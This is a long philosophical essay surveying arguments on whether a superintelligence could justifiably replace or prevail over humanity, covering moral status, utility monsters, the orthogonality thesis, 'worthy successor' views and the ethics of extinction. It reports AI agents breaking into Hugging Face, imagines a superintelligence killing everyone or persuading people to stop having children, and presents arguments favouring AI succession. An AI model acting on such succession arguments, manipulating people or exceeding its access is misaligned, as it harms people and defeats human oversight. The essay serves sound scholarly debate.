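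Even if a superintelligence had more of everything that makes humans matter, the philosophers Peter Singer and Tom Regan would still reject step 1. Singer's *Animal Liberation* (1975) argues that equal interests deserve equal weight, so a pig's pain counts as much as an equal pain in a human. Regan's *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983) argues that animals with desires and a life that can go well or badly for them have a value of their own, equal to anyone else's, and that nobody may treat them merely as resources. If either is right, people have good reason to stop eating pigs, and no reason to let a superintelligence treat humans the way humans now treat pigs.

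This reply does not protect humans in every conflict. Singer thinks that killing a being with plans for its future is usually worse than killing one without them, so destroying a superintelligence with elaborate plans might be even worse. Regan imagined four people and a dog in a lifeboat that can hold only four of them. He would throw out the dog, because a dog loses less by dying than a person does. If a superintelligence would lose even more, the same reasoning might favor throwing out a person to save it. But everyone in Regan's lifeboat will drown if all five stay aboard, and his reasoning would not justify a passing superintelligence seizing the boat.

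### Is there a level above persons?

The philosopher Allen Buchanan (2009) accepts that persons have a higher moral status than animals but doubts that anything could have a higher status than persons. Moral status means mattering morally for one's own sake, and a person is roughly a being that can understand reasons and answer for its actions. Buchanan thinks that everyone above this threshold has equal status. Similarly, everyone above the voting age gets one vote, even though a forty-year-old may have much better judgement than an eighteen-year-old.

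Buchanan was writing about humans who enhance their minds, but his reply also applies to AI. A superintelligence above the threshold for personhood would have the same status as any human and the same duty to respect other persons. Humans, in turn, could not treat it merely as a tool.

Critics find it suspicious that the scale should stop at humans. If the difference in capacity between a mouse and a human matters so much, an equally large difference above humans ought to matter too. Buchanan's defenders can answer that humans, unlike mice, can make promises, give reasons and hold one another to account, and could still do so if another being did it better. This is a good answer for most adults. But babies cannot be held to account for their actions, and some people with severe cognitive disabilities never can be, so the threshold does not explain why they are entitled to more than a mouse.

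Thomas Douglas (2013) argues in *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status* that Buchanan's reply fails. He and others discuss the danger that it could become permissible to harm ordinary people in more circumstances than it is now. Many people think a scientist may kill a mouse, but not a human, to develop a medicine that will save human lives. If a superintelligence had a high enough moral status, it might become permissible to kill a human to save it.

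In *How to Count Animals, more or less* (2019), Shelly Kagan argues that the same benefit or harm counts for more if it happens to a being with a higher moral status. Jeff McMahan has also explored whether beings with far greater mental capacities could have a higher status than people. If a mouse had a status of 0.01, a human 1 and a superintelligence 100, a gain of just over half a unit of welfare for the superintelligence would outweigh a loss of 50 units for a human.

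That result is alarming, and it is hard to dismiss for anyone who gives the mouse's welfare less weight because its mind is limited. But the calculation multiplies welfare by status, and a system that feels nothing may have no welfare to multiply, however high its status. Most people who rank animals below humans still agree that torturing a cat for fun is wrong. At best, the argument from animals would allow a superintelligence to do to humans what humans may do to animals for a sufficiently good reason, which is probably much less than what humans actually do to them.

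### What if it would enjoy the resources more?

A superintelligence might have a strong claim on the world's resources even if its status were no higher than a human's, because it might benefit more from them. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster" that always gains far more happiness from people's sacrifices than those people lose. Someone who wanted only to maximise total happiness would have to sacrifice everyone to the monster. Nozick intended this as an objection to utilitarianism.

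*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) argues that digital minds could make the utility monster a practical problem. It uses the term "super-beneficiaries" for beings that are much better than humans at turning resources into well-being. Computers run far faster than brains, so a digital mind might fit years of happy experience into a short time. *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'* adds that such minds could greatly outnumber people, because making a new one would take so little time.

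Shulman and Bostrom argue that the problem remains for people who reject utilitarianism too. Even if nobody violated anyone's rights, super-beneficiaries might have a stronger claim than humans to state aid or natural resources, which would leave less for humans.

Suppose people and digital minds have to divide 100 units of electricity. The first few units matter most to people, who use them for food and heating. People's welfare is 100 times the square root of the number of units they get, while the digital minds' welfare rises by 50 with every unit.

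| Units for people | People's welfare | Digital minds' welfare | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 316 | 4,500 | 4,816 |
| 5 | 224 | 4,750 | 4,974 |
| 1 | 100 | 4,950 | 5,050 |
| 0 | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

The total is highest when people get one unit. But if people need at least 5 units to stay alive, one unit is useless, and the total is highest when they get nothing. Someone who cared only about the total would let all the people die to raise it from 4,974 to 5,000, about half of one percent. With 10 units, people would have almost a third of the welfare they could get from all the electricity, and the digital minds would still have nine tenths of theirs.

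*Super-beneficiaries* mentions hedging against moral error as a reason not to give such beings everything. For example, people might be wrong about whether the digital minds feel anything. If the chance that they feel nothing is more than about 11%, the expected total in this example is higher with 5 units for people than with none. But this hedge protects people less if digital minds are more efficient. If they gained 500 from each unit instead of 50, the chance that they felt nothing would have to be more than 91%. A firmer protection for people would have to rest on something other than the total, such as a right to enough to live on.

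*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* argues that Shulman and Bostrom mix up two ways in which digital minds could outweigh people. They define a super-beneficiary as an individual that gets more from resources than any human, but some of their reasons for expecting super-beneficiaries are reasons to expect a great many digital minds. A billion minds that each benefit as much as a human are a large population with ordinary claims, not super-beneficiaries. They would still be a problem for others who need the same resources, especially if a company could get a larger share of the electricity by making another billion copies.

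None of these claims depends on superior intelligence. A digital mind that is not very intelligent could get enormous pleasure from electricity, while the pi calculator might get none. A strong claim to a share also doesn't entitle anyone to seize it. A poor family may have a better claim to public housing than a rich one, but it has no right to break into the rich family's house.

### Who would be to blame?

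A superintelligence might also prevail over humans without wronging anyone if it is not a moral agent, meaning a being that can understand moral reasons and act on them. A lion does not wrong a zebra by eating it, and an earthquake does not wrong the people it kills. But an earthquake has no right to destroy a town either, because the idea of a right does not apply to it, and towns still need safe buildings.

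A superintelligence, unlike an earthquake, would have builders who could be held responsible for the harm it did. If a man keeps a tiger in his flat and it mauls a neighbour, he is to blame even though the tiger is innocent. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), water from an English mill owner's reservoir burst through old mine shafts into a neighbour's colliery. The mill owner had hired contractors to build the reservoir and had not been careless himself, but the House of Lords held him liable because he had collected something on his land that was likely to do damage if it escaped.

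Moral blame usually requires more than legal liability, because it depends on what someone knew or should have known. The heads of several AI companies have warned publicly that their technology could be catastrophic, so they could hardly claim they didn't know the risk. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, it made sense to ask OpenAI for an explanation, whether or not the agents could be blamed.

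The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap", because their makers cannot fully predict or control what they will do. This is a fair excuse for a programmer whose harmless-looking software does something bizarre, but a much weaker one for a company that builds a powerful system knowing it cannot predict what the system will do. The blame may also be spread over thousands of engineers, investors and officials, and a junior engineer probably deserves less of it than the chief executive who set the schedule.

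If a superintelligence were a moral agent, it could do wrong like anyone else. GPT-4o could already produce an explanation of why it would be wrong to give people tumours for medical trials, whether or not it would act on that explanation. We excuse a lion because it can't understand why its victims object, but that excuse becomes weaker for a system the better it understands why farmers object to losing their fields. The system's guilt would not clear the company that built it, just as a guard's guilt for an assault does not clear an employer who knew about his temper when hiring him.

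## Would a superintelligence's purposes be better than ours?

If a superintelligence defeated humanity, the result would not be good just because the superintelligence was stronger or its victory was inevitable. Anyone who endorses that outcome must believe the superintelligence would do something worthwhile with the world. Many people find this easy to believe because they expect a far more intelligent mind to be wiser and kinder too. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett describe an unspoken assumption that AI systems become more moral as they perform better.

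The orthogonality thesis contradicts the assumption that a more intelligent mind would have better purposes. Bostrom, who named the thesis, holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A mind could plan better than any human and want only to calculate more digits of pi.

The orthogonality thesis has a few exceptions. A thermostat can't have world peace as a goal because it can't represent the idea, and a highly intelligent system whose main goal was to be unintelligent would not stay intelligent for long. The thesis also doesn't settle whether engineers are as likely to build a machine that aims to calculate pi as one with a conscience.

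Some support for the thesis comes from Hume, who thought reason shows people how to get what they want but can't by itself make them want anything. More recent support comes from the way engineers train AI systems. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward for some of them and becomes more likely to repeat those. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), the philosopher Leonard Dung points out that engineers can train a system to earn almost any reward they specify. Some game-playing systems have become very good at collecting points in ways their makers never intended, such as moving in circles forever.

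Dung acknowledges limits to this argument. A system learns badly if rewards come too rarely, and nobody knows whether a wide variety of rewards could teach all the skills a superintelligence needs. The leading AI systems also learn from an enormous amount of human writing before receiving any rewards, which may make some goals much more likely than others. The argument is therefore good evidence that intelligence does not guarantee good goals, but weak evidence about how often intelligent systems will have them.

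### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Yudkowsky, who now wants to halt the development of superintelligence, began on the other side. In *Staring into the Singularity* (1996), which he wrote as a teenager, he wanted someone to build a superintelligence as soon as possible, and he took its side in any conflict with humanity. He wasn't indifferent to people, since he also hoped that it would put an end to hunger, disease and death. Over the next few years he relied on an argument that went roughly as follows:

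1. Either something is truly worth doing, or nothing is.
2. If nothing is, it makes no difference what anyone builds.
3. If something is, a superintelligence is more likely than a human to find out what.
4. Once it has found out, it will do it.

According to this argument, a superintelligence is worth building in either case. Step 2 is hasty, because people who believe nothing is objectively worthwhile still mind very much if someone tries to kill them. But Yudkowsky gave up the argument mainly because of step 4.

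He described his change of mind in a series of blog posts in 2008. In about 2000 he had begun to plan for the possibility that there was no objective purpose to find. Deciding what the system should do in that case made him think about where its goals would come from. He gradually came to see an AI as a physical process that does what its design makes it do. It would look for the right thing to do only if its design gave it that aim, and finding the answer would not by itself make the AI act on it. In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) he treated a machine's goodwill towards people as something engineers would have to build. He later thought his original plan could have killed everyone.

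His change of mind proves little by itself, since people also change their minds for bad reasons, but his reason was a good one. A chess program that could work out the meaning of life in a spare second would have no reason to do so unless the answer might help it at chess.

### Could a mind outgrow its goals?

The British philosopher Nick Land, whose writing influenced effective accelerationism, attacked the orthogonality thesis in blog posts from 2013. He thinks that the aims other people call instrumental, such as self-preservation, acquiring resources and above all becoming more intelligent, are the only final goals that last. He argues that a mind that uses its intelligence to improve itself will outcompete a mind that uses it for anything else. On this view, an interest in paperclips is left over from the mind's makers, and a mind devoted to thinking would outgrow it.

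Suppose one system puts everything into improving itself and becomes 10% more capable each month, while another diverts some effort to making paperclips and improves by 9%. After ten years, the first system is about three times as capable as the second. If they are competing for the same resources, that difference could well decide which system gets them.

But a sensible paperclip maker would also put everything into improving itself until it had beaten its rivals, and only then make paperclips. For those ten years it would behave exactly like the system that loves thinking for its own sake. Competition can therefore favour minds that pursue intelligence without favouring minds that want nothing else. Land's argument is stronger if the competition never ends, because the paperclip maker can then never safely stop improving itself, but it would still want paperclips.

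Land also argues that final goals have only ever arisen in nature when a means became an end. For example, sex helped animals leave offspring, and people now want it even when they use contraception. This is plausible as history, but it hardly suggests that minds converge, since the same process gave people tastes for things as different as sugar, gossip and football.

The systems that won would not necessarily have better purposes. A system whose only purpose was to think might cover the farms with computing halls, just as the pi calculator did, and calculating pi is itself a kind of thinking. Land doesn't claim that people would enjoy the result.

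### Knowing what is right and wanting to do it

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Some realists expect sufficiently intelligent minds to agree on these truths, much as mathematicians on distant planets would presumably agree about prime numbers. If they are right, a superintelligence might know better than people what is worth pursuing.

One argument for expecting a superintelligence to act on that knowledge is that moral reasoning is part of intelligence. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that people can ask whether their goals make sense, so a superintelligence should be able to do so too. It would presumably realize that making endless paperclips is not worthwhile. Peter Railton suggests, based partly on research on psychopaths, that learning to respond to a situation's moral features and learning to respond to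 its other features may depend on each other. If so, it might be hard to build a highly intelligent system with no moral sensitivity.

Dung replies that a system can know what is right without caring about it. It might write the best ethics papers ever published and still aim only to make paperclips. It could also reconsider its goal but, like Omohundro's chess robot, would normally keep it.

People sometimes change their final goals, as when an ambitious banker becomes a monk. Dung answers that an AI's final goals may be more like the human drives for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. The comparison is imperfect, because hunger strikers starve themselves for a cause. But they remain hungry, so one could say that they overrule the drive without losing it, and a system with only one final goal would have no other goal that could overrule it. Dung also thinks that humans and machines may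 differ here, because training can fix an AI's goals independently of its reasoning.

In a summary of his paper, Dung mentions an argument by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who observed that very few great scientists and intellectuals supported Nazi Germany. This is weak evidence about machines. Many of those scientists were Jewish and had good reasons to oppose the Nazis that had nothing to do with intelligence, while two German Nobel laureates in physics, Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, were enthusiastic Nazis. Even if cleverer people tend to be better, they start with human feelings that a machine might lack.

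A second argument relies on moral internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is thereby motivated to do it. If internalism is true, moral truths exist, and a superintelligence knows them, then it seems the superintelligence must be motivated to act morally. Dung takes this argument from the mathematician Olle Häggström. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27% would hold both, but Dung thinks realists are less likely than others to be internalists.

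Dung also thinks that internalism gives no protection even if it is true. A strict internalist can accept that a professor of ethics might give excellent advice and feel no inclination to follow any of it, but she would say that the professor is not making genuine moral judgements. Similarly, if a superintelligence announced that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, the internalist would conclude that it had not really meant what it said, a conclusion that Dung says is not comforting.

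Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, reached a similar conclusion after considering three ways intelligence might lead to kindness. A system might find it useful to treat people well, have a lasting benevolent disposition, or come to value human welfare for its own sake. They judged each of these insufficient or unlikely unless someone deliberately designed the system for it.

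Dung allows that a perfectly moral superintelligence might still end humanity if that were the right thing to do, and he thinks people probably ought not to resist in that case. But they would need a way to tell such a system from one that merely argued very well, since a system that wanted their farmland would also have a strong reason to learn to argue about ethics.

### How might a sentient superintelligence judge people?

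In *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, Van Belle (July 2026) asks how sentient machines, meaning machines that can feel, might treat people, rather than the usual question of how people should treat them. He compares the situation to learning that a fleet of aliens who have watched all of humanity's television will arrive in 2040. He suggests eight principles that a sentient superintelligence might follow.

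| Principle | What it could mean for people | Van Belle's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| "Recurprocity" | It treats people as it hopes its own successor will treat it | High |
| Increasing morality | It is more compassionate and fair because it is more sentient | Low |
| Finer moral distinctions | It judges individuals separately from humanity as a whole | High |
| Greater variety | Some superintelligences are far kinder than people and others far crueller | High |
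| Insurance | It preserves humans in case they have something it can't replace | High |
| Precaution | It protects beings that may be able to feel | High |
| Family ties | It favours its makers, as children may favour their parents | Low |
| Gradualism | It puts its own needs above those of less sentient species | High |

Van Belle has little confidence in the two principles that would make a superintelligence kind simply because of what it is or who made it, and high confidence that it would put its own needs first. He says that he has no empirical evidence for the list and that his confidence levels are subjective. He also assumes that the superintelligence has moral beliefs and acts on them, which Dung doubts.

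The more reassuring principles protect people less than they seem to. The first is a version of the Melians' argument and has the same weakness. A system could satisfy the insurance principle by keeping a few thousand people in a reserve. People in Britain still eat lobsters, even though British law recognises them as sentient on precautionary grounds.

Van Belle recommends training AI on morally better data and giving it more beneficial aims, and thinks people should also behave better. These may be good ideas anyway, but a superintelligence would judge people by their record only if it cared how they behaved.

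### Could artificial lives be better than human ones?

So far the evidence suggests that a superintelligence could easily have purposes no better than those of the pi calculator. Its purposes might still be good, though, and some philosophers think that people should step aside for a successor whose life would be better than theirs. Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), gives the clearest argument for this:

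1. If people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should do so, even if this changes who will exist.
2. They will be able to create artificial beings whose lives are much better than human lives and use resources more efficiently.
3. Humanity could die out gradually at a comparatively low cost to the people then alive.
4. So people should let humanity die out and devote its resources to artificial beings.

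Shiller defends the first step by comparing it to a more familiar duty. Most people think it would be wrong to ruin the climate for a small economic gain, even if the people who suffered from it would not have been born otherwise. He argues that there is no clear line between a duty not to make the future worse and a duty to make it better. Some will disagree, because a couple who decide against having a happy child do not seem to wrong anyone, whereas a couple who poison a well that children will drink from do.

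Shiller rules out force and suicide, and does not want to bar anyone from having children. Instead, each generation might be smaller than the one before. If each were half the size of the last, humanity would take 33 generations, or about a thousand years, to shrink from 8 billion people to one. He thinks the last humans need not be lonely, since they would have artificial offspring for company. But many people want human grandchildren very much, and for them going without would be a significant loss.

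A critic might prefer curing human faults to replacing humans. Shiller replies that starting afresh is probably easier than repairing bodies and minds that did not evolve to be repaired, and that even perfect humans would need a lot of food and space. Another objection is that humans are valuable for the diversity they add. Shiller answers that artificial beings could be even more varied, and that a token number of people could remain in small communities. This reply is sensible, but letting some people remain means abandoning human extinction, the most startling part of his thesis.

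The second step matters most for a superintelligence with purposes of its own. Shiller assumes that designers will be able to give artificial beings any morally relevant traits they like and make them wise, caring and good-humoured. He calls it somewhat selfish to worry that people might fail to predict or control machines smarter than they are. But people who worry about this doubt that designers will have that power. If designers lack it, his argument gives no reason to welcome the system they create by accident.

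Shiller admits that readers may treat his argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions. They could deny that artificial minds are possible or that anyone could recognise them, hold that humans have irreplaceable value, or argue that people owe very little to future generations. He considers these replies and finds none of them persuasive.

### When would an unaligned AI be valuable?

In 2018, the AI researcher Paul Christiano considered what would happen if designers failed to align an AI. He called an AI a good successor if he would rather hand it the universe than take a gamble with a 90% chance of an aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. If extinction has zero value, a good successor must be at least 90% as valuable as an aligned AI.

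Christiano thought many people imagine AI systems as humanity's children and so are happy to let them do whatever they like. In a passage that Matthew Barnett quotes in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Christiano answered that comparing them to corporations would be just as accurate. An automated PepsiCo might spread through the universe, doing some strange equivalent of maximising profit. He also warned against confusing a being that deserves kindness with one that deserves power. A conscious AI could have a strong claim not to suffer and still be a terrible ruler. Companies may also learn to build systems that are very good at seeming lovable.

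Christiano thought that some unaligned AIs would be good successors. In his thought experiment, researchers could simulate the evolution of a whole civilisation and release it into the real world before it had built an AI of its own. Its members would have had to learn to live together, much as humans did, and the researchers could first test whether they would release another civilisation in the same position. Christiano admitted that this was an extremely impractical way to build an AI, but he used it to argue that a mind can be worth trusting without having exactly the same preferences as humans.

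One could object that such a civilisation would be a good successor only because its values resembled human ones. In that case, the gap between an aligned AI and a good unaligned one would be small. Christiano still preferred an aligned AI, because people could then keep thinking about what they wanted before doing anything irreversible. His rough guess was that what an unaligned AI would do for its own sake might be worth a quarter of what people would lose by failing at alignment, though he thought further reflection could move the figure to zero or above 90%.

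Barnett is more optimistic. He considers the question mainly as a total utilitarian would, judging a world by the total well-being in it. If an AI can be happy or have its wishes fulfilled, a utilitarian has no reason to mind whether those wishes are human. Barnett doesn't think the satisfaction a person gets from a luxury watch is much nobler than satisfaction from a paperclip. A civilisation of conscious paperclip makers could be full of happy lives, even though the paperclips were worthless.

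He also doubts that unaligned systems would be very alien. They would learn from human data and pick up human ideas about what is valuable, even if their preferences weren't exactly what their makers wanted. And he thinks people overestimate how good an aligned future would be by utilitarian standards. Most humans seek comfort and wealth for themselves and their families rather than trying to fill the universe with happy beings, and they breed vast numbers of conscious animals to eat. He finds it plausible that alignment makes little difference by utilitarian standards, though he thinks it clearly benefits the people alive at the time.

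Barnett is right that a being can be happy pursuing a goal unfamiliar to us, and that human control does not guarantee a happy universe. His argument from training data is weaker, because he accepts that an AI could learn human concepts without acquiring human preferences. One commenter on his essay pointed out that beings in an AI civilisation would probably spend far more time producing than consuming. How well their lives went might then depend on what their work was like, and fear and stress could be useful ways of getting them to work.

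### What would make a successor worthy?

Faggella thinks only some AIs would deserve to replace humanity. In his essays and talks, the two conditions he has put first are that a worthy successor should be conscious and that it should keep creating new abilities and forms for itself, as life has done since the first cells. He uses Spinoza's word "potentia" for this store of possible powers.

Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, says that he once believed something similar. He now asks by what standard anyone could declare humanity inferior, unworthy and irredeemable, and suspects Faggella of misanthropy. But Faggella's position doesn't require a low opinion of humanity, since a person can think highly of a school and still want to replace it with a better one. Shapiro makes a stronger point when he says that superiority would not show that the superior being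 must take over the cosmos. The second condition is also a poor guide to worth on its own, since a system that kept inventing better ways to calculate pi would have a great deal of potentia.

Scott Alexander's conditions, in Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), are easier to picture. In his optimistic story, AIs resemble humans but are cleverer. They argue about politics, put up monuments to the great robots of the past and make art that people can't follow but that is still beautiful. In the pessimistic one, an unconscious paperclip maximiser kills everyone and then destroys all records of human history, because they contain atoms it can use. Alexander expects something in between by default, and would judge it by a few features:

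- whether the successors are conscious
- whether they are separate individuals rather than one enormous mind
- whether they care about art, philosophy and science for more than their usefulness

Even a paperclip maximiser would study physics, but it might have no use for music. Alexander does not expect people to solve the problem by merging with AI. He points out that surgeons could put guns in people's arms, but nobody wants them to. For about ten years after a computer beat the world chess champion, teams of humans and computers played better than computers alone, but the human partner no longer adds anything.

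He also cares how the successors come to power. He thinks people should fight back, if they could, against a fleet of cultured, conscious aliens that planned to kill everyone and take the Earth. In his view, aliens who would do that are not as superior as they think. He would be most willing to accept replacement by AIs that did not want to replace people by force.

### Would anyone be there to enjoy it?

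Both Faggella and Alexander require a worthy successor to be conscious, because it seems that a world in which nobody feels anything couldn't be good for anyone. A utilitarian who cares only about fulfilled preferences may disagree. But many people who hope for a worthy successor would be horrified to learn that they had handed the universe to a machine that feels nothing.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks this could easily happen. He argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that computation may not be enough for consciousness, which he believes depends on being alive. He considers conscious AI unlikely on the technology's present course, but more plausible if machines become more like brains or living things. Some who share his doubts stress that living things continually produce and maintain themselves, a property called autopoiesis. In *Minimal Autopoiesis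 in an AI System*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel does not see why consciousness should need autopoiesis, and argues that engineers could design a standard AI system to have it anyway.

Barnett points to octopuses, which many people believe to be conscious. Their last common ancestor with humans was a primitive worm that lived more than 500 million years ago. If consciousness evolved separately in both lines, it may not be very rare, and a machine that had to cope with a complex world might develop it too. The argument is reasonable, but octopuses and humans are both animals with nerve cells and bodies to keep alive, so Seth could accept all of it.

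In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, another page of their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares say that they care about minds of every kind and want humanity to build superintelligence one day. They call their values cosmopolitan, meaning that they would welcome a universe full of strange civilisations. They oppose building a superintelligence now because they think it would probably prevent such a universe. In their view, most possible minds do not value variety, and one that wanted all the resources for itself would leave no room for others. It would destroy human civilisation and any young alien civilisations it reached.

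Soares illustrates this with a parable about an engineer who is relieved to hear that an AI's goals will be complex. The AI kills everyone, takes apart the stars and builds galaxies of puppet shows, in which vaguely human figures perform strange dances and never say the same thing twice. The shows are complex, as the engineer had hoped, but nobody is watching them, because the AI has no feelings and has dismantled itself to make room for more shows.

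*Losing the Future* gives reasons to expect little happiness in a future shaped by a superintelligence. The chess computer Deep Blue played very well without enjoying it, and the paper speculates that a superintelligence could likewise manage without feelings. It would then have no reason to give itself any. If it started out conscious, it might remove its consciousness as a waste of energy. On this view, happiness will be common in the distant future only if something powerful wants it there for its own sake.

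That last claim is too strong as a general rule, since evolution produced happiness without wanting anything. It is more plausible for a superintelligence that can redesign its own mind and has no use for happiness. But if Barnett is right that consciousness arises naturally in sophisticated minds, there may be no unconscious design that is more efficient for it to switch to. Yudkowsky and Soares also assume that one mind will control nearly everything, whereas several competing systems might allow more variety.

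They are less certain than the parable suggests. They call their view of consciousness "just a guess", and put the chance that a superintelligence will care about consciousness significantly below 50%, and the chance that it will care about happy experiences lower still. A happy future is therefore possible, but they argue that a serious risk of losing all happiness for ever is enough reason not to build the system.

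### How good would the successor's world have to be?

A simple calculation shows how much depends on these guesses. Let *H* be the expected value of a future that people control, allowing for the chance that they ruin it. Suppose a successor has a 0.5 chance of being conscious and, if it is, a 0.2 chance of having a good world. Let *V* be the value of that good world, and suppose every other result is worth nothing. The expected value of the successor's future is then 0.5 × 0.2 × *V* = 0.1*V*, so *V* has to be ten times *H* to match the human-led future.

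| Chance that the successor is conscious | Chance that its world is good if so | Value needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.2 times *H* |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 10 times *H* |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 33 times *H* |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 100 times *H* |

None of these probabilities is a measurement. Seth would presumably choose a row near the bottom, and Barnett one near the top. Someone who thinks fulfilled preferences matter even without consciousness could leave out the first column. With a 0.2 chance of a good world, they would then need only five times *H*.

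Ten times the value of a human-led future is not an absurd amount. Like Nozick's utility monster, digital minds might get far more happiness than people from the same amount of electricity. But people who kept control could also create such minds, and could take their time. Suppose they have a probability *q* of eventually making a world worth at least *V*, and their other possible futures have an average value of at least zero. Then *H* is at least *q* × *V*. If *q* is more than 0.1, the human-led future is worth more than the gamble, however good the successor's world might be.

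This is close to Christiano's reason for wanting to keep the options open. A commenter made a similar point to Barnett, who replied that it assumes the human species' values are special. The two sides therefore disagree about human beings almost as much as about machines. If people would spend the galaxies on luxuries for themselves, *q* could be tiny.

The calculation also leaves out suffering. The original figures give a 0.4 chance that the successor is conscious but its world is not good. The calculation values all those worlds at zero, but some could contain enormous numbers of miserable minds. If there were a 0.1 chance of a world as bad as the good one is good, the two would cancel out and the gamble would be worth nothing, even if *V* were a million times *H*. Human-led futures could also contain terrible suffering, as factory farms already do, so a fair comparison must include suffering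 on both sides.

The sum also leaves out the wrong of killing anyone. Most people think a surgeon may not kill a healthy patient and use his organs to save five others. If a superintelligence killed 8 billion people and then built a happy civilisation that lasted for billions of years, their deaths would barely change the total. Shiller and Alexander would both object to such a succession, because Shiller's argument excludes force and Alexander thinks rights to life and liberty come before the question of who is superior.

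## What would humans lose?

If a superintelligence killed everyone, the most obvious loss would be 8 billion lives. Philosophers disagree about whether anything more would be lost. Émile P. Torres distinguishes going extinct, the process that ends when the last person dies, from being extinct, the state of the world afterwards. People often make a similar distinction about their own deaths, since someone can dread dying of cancer but not mind the thought of being dead.

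Nearly everyone agrees that going extinct would be bad if people suffered or died early against their will. People disagree about whether the state of being extinct would be good, bad or neither, and Torres sorts their positions into three groups: equivalence, further-loss and pro-extinctionist views.

### Would an empty world be bad?

According to equivalence views, extinction is exactly as bad as the suffering and early deaths that bring it about. The empty world afterwards is not an additional harm, because nobody is there to suffer from it. If everyone freely chose not to have children and the last people died peacefully in old age, nothing bad would have happened on these views.

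Torres broadly accepts an equivalence view but still thinks there are very strong reasons to prevent a catastrophe that would kill everyone. Such a catastrophe might also cause kinds of suffering that smaller ones do not. A man dying in an ordinary war can hope that his daughter will survive it, but he would lose that hope if he knew that everyone was going to die. People also comfort each other in hard times by saying that it isn't the end of the world, which would no longer be true.

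The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reaches a similar conclusion in *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017). She relies on contractualism, which holds, roughly, that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject a principle that allowed it. Farmers could reasonably reject a principle that let the pi calculator starve them. But people who never exist can't reject anything, so nobody wrongs them by failing to create them. She concludes that extinction would be permissible if it did no involuntary harm to anyone alive.

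Further-loss views hold that being extinct is also bad, and often that it is much worse than the process of going extinct. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. With today's population, the first war would kill 7.92 billion people and the second would kill 80 million more. Parfit still thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because the survivors of the first war could rebuild and have descendants. The astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that 500 trillion people, more than 60,000 times the number alive now, could still be born if humanity lasted another 10 million years.

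Parfit's comparison assumes that the survivors have a future of their own. If a superintelligence spared 1% of people but kept them in a reserve and never let their numbers grow, much of what he feared losing would be gone anyway.

Equivalence and further-loss views disagree mainly about whether it is a loss when a happy person never exists. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought so, and called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". That seems harsh on people who have wronged nobody. Besides missing happiness, further losses could include art, friendship, unfinished science or the memory of the dead. The philosopher Günther Anders wrote that extinction would make everyone who had ever lived die a second time, because nobody would remember them.

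A successor could make up for some of these losses but not others. Someone who counts only happiness might be satisfied if the successor's world held a large population of happy machines. A superintelligence with good archives could prevent Anders's second death, in which the dead are forgotten. But it couldn't replace human family celebrations by holding celebrations of its own.

Pro-extinctionists think being extinct would be better than continuing to exist. David Benatar argues that the absence of pain is good even if nobody is there to enjoy it, whereas the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody misses it. An empty world therefore has an advantage over any world with pain in it, however much pleasure that world contains. A critic can ask why the absence of pain should count in favour of an empty world if the absence of pleasure doesn't count against it. Other pro-extinctionists,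 such as the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, whose motto is "May we live long and die out", are more concerned about the damage humans do to other species.

### Three ways a superintelligence could replace humanity

The three families give different verdicts on what a superintelligence might do.

| View | It kills everyone | It persuades everyone to have no children | It rules kindly and for ever |
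|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Terrible, because of the suffering and early deaths | Not bad, if people choose freely and the last of them live well | Not extinction, so any objection must come from elsewhere, such as the value of freedom |
| Further-loss | Terrible, and worse because of everything that will now never happen | Very bad, even if nobody suffers | Better than extinction, but people may never achieve what they could have |
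| Pro-extinctionist | Usually terrible, though the empty world that follows is an improvement | Good, or at least better than continuing | Usually worse than dying out painlessly, because people will still be born and suffer |

The killing would be wrong on almost all of these views. Benatar accepts extinction only if it happens because people stop having children, and most other pro-extinctionists also reject force. One exception is the Gaia Liberation Front, a fringe group that has called for someone to exterminate humanity with engineered diseases. Another possible exception comes from the Greek philosopher Epicurus, who taught that death cannot harm the person who dies. A follower of Epicurus who also held an equivalence view might see nothing bad in a superintelligence killing everyone instantly in their sleep.

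Someone can therefore welcome succession without accepting any killing. Shiller's proposal for gradual replacement, for example, belongs in the second column of verdicts. Anyone who would welcome even a violent succession also needs to argue that what follows would justify the deaths, and should be willing to say so.

The second case is more troubling than it seems, because a superintelligence might be extremely good at persuasion. Torres imagines it winning people over with good philosophical arguments. But if it could have persuaded the same people to have six children each, their agreement would be weak evidence that the arguments were good, and would hardly count as a free choice. It might also not argue at all, and instead supply artificial companions that people preferred to husbands and wives.

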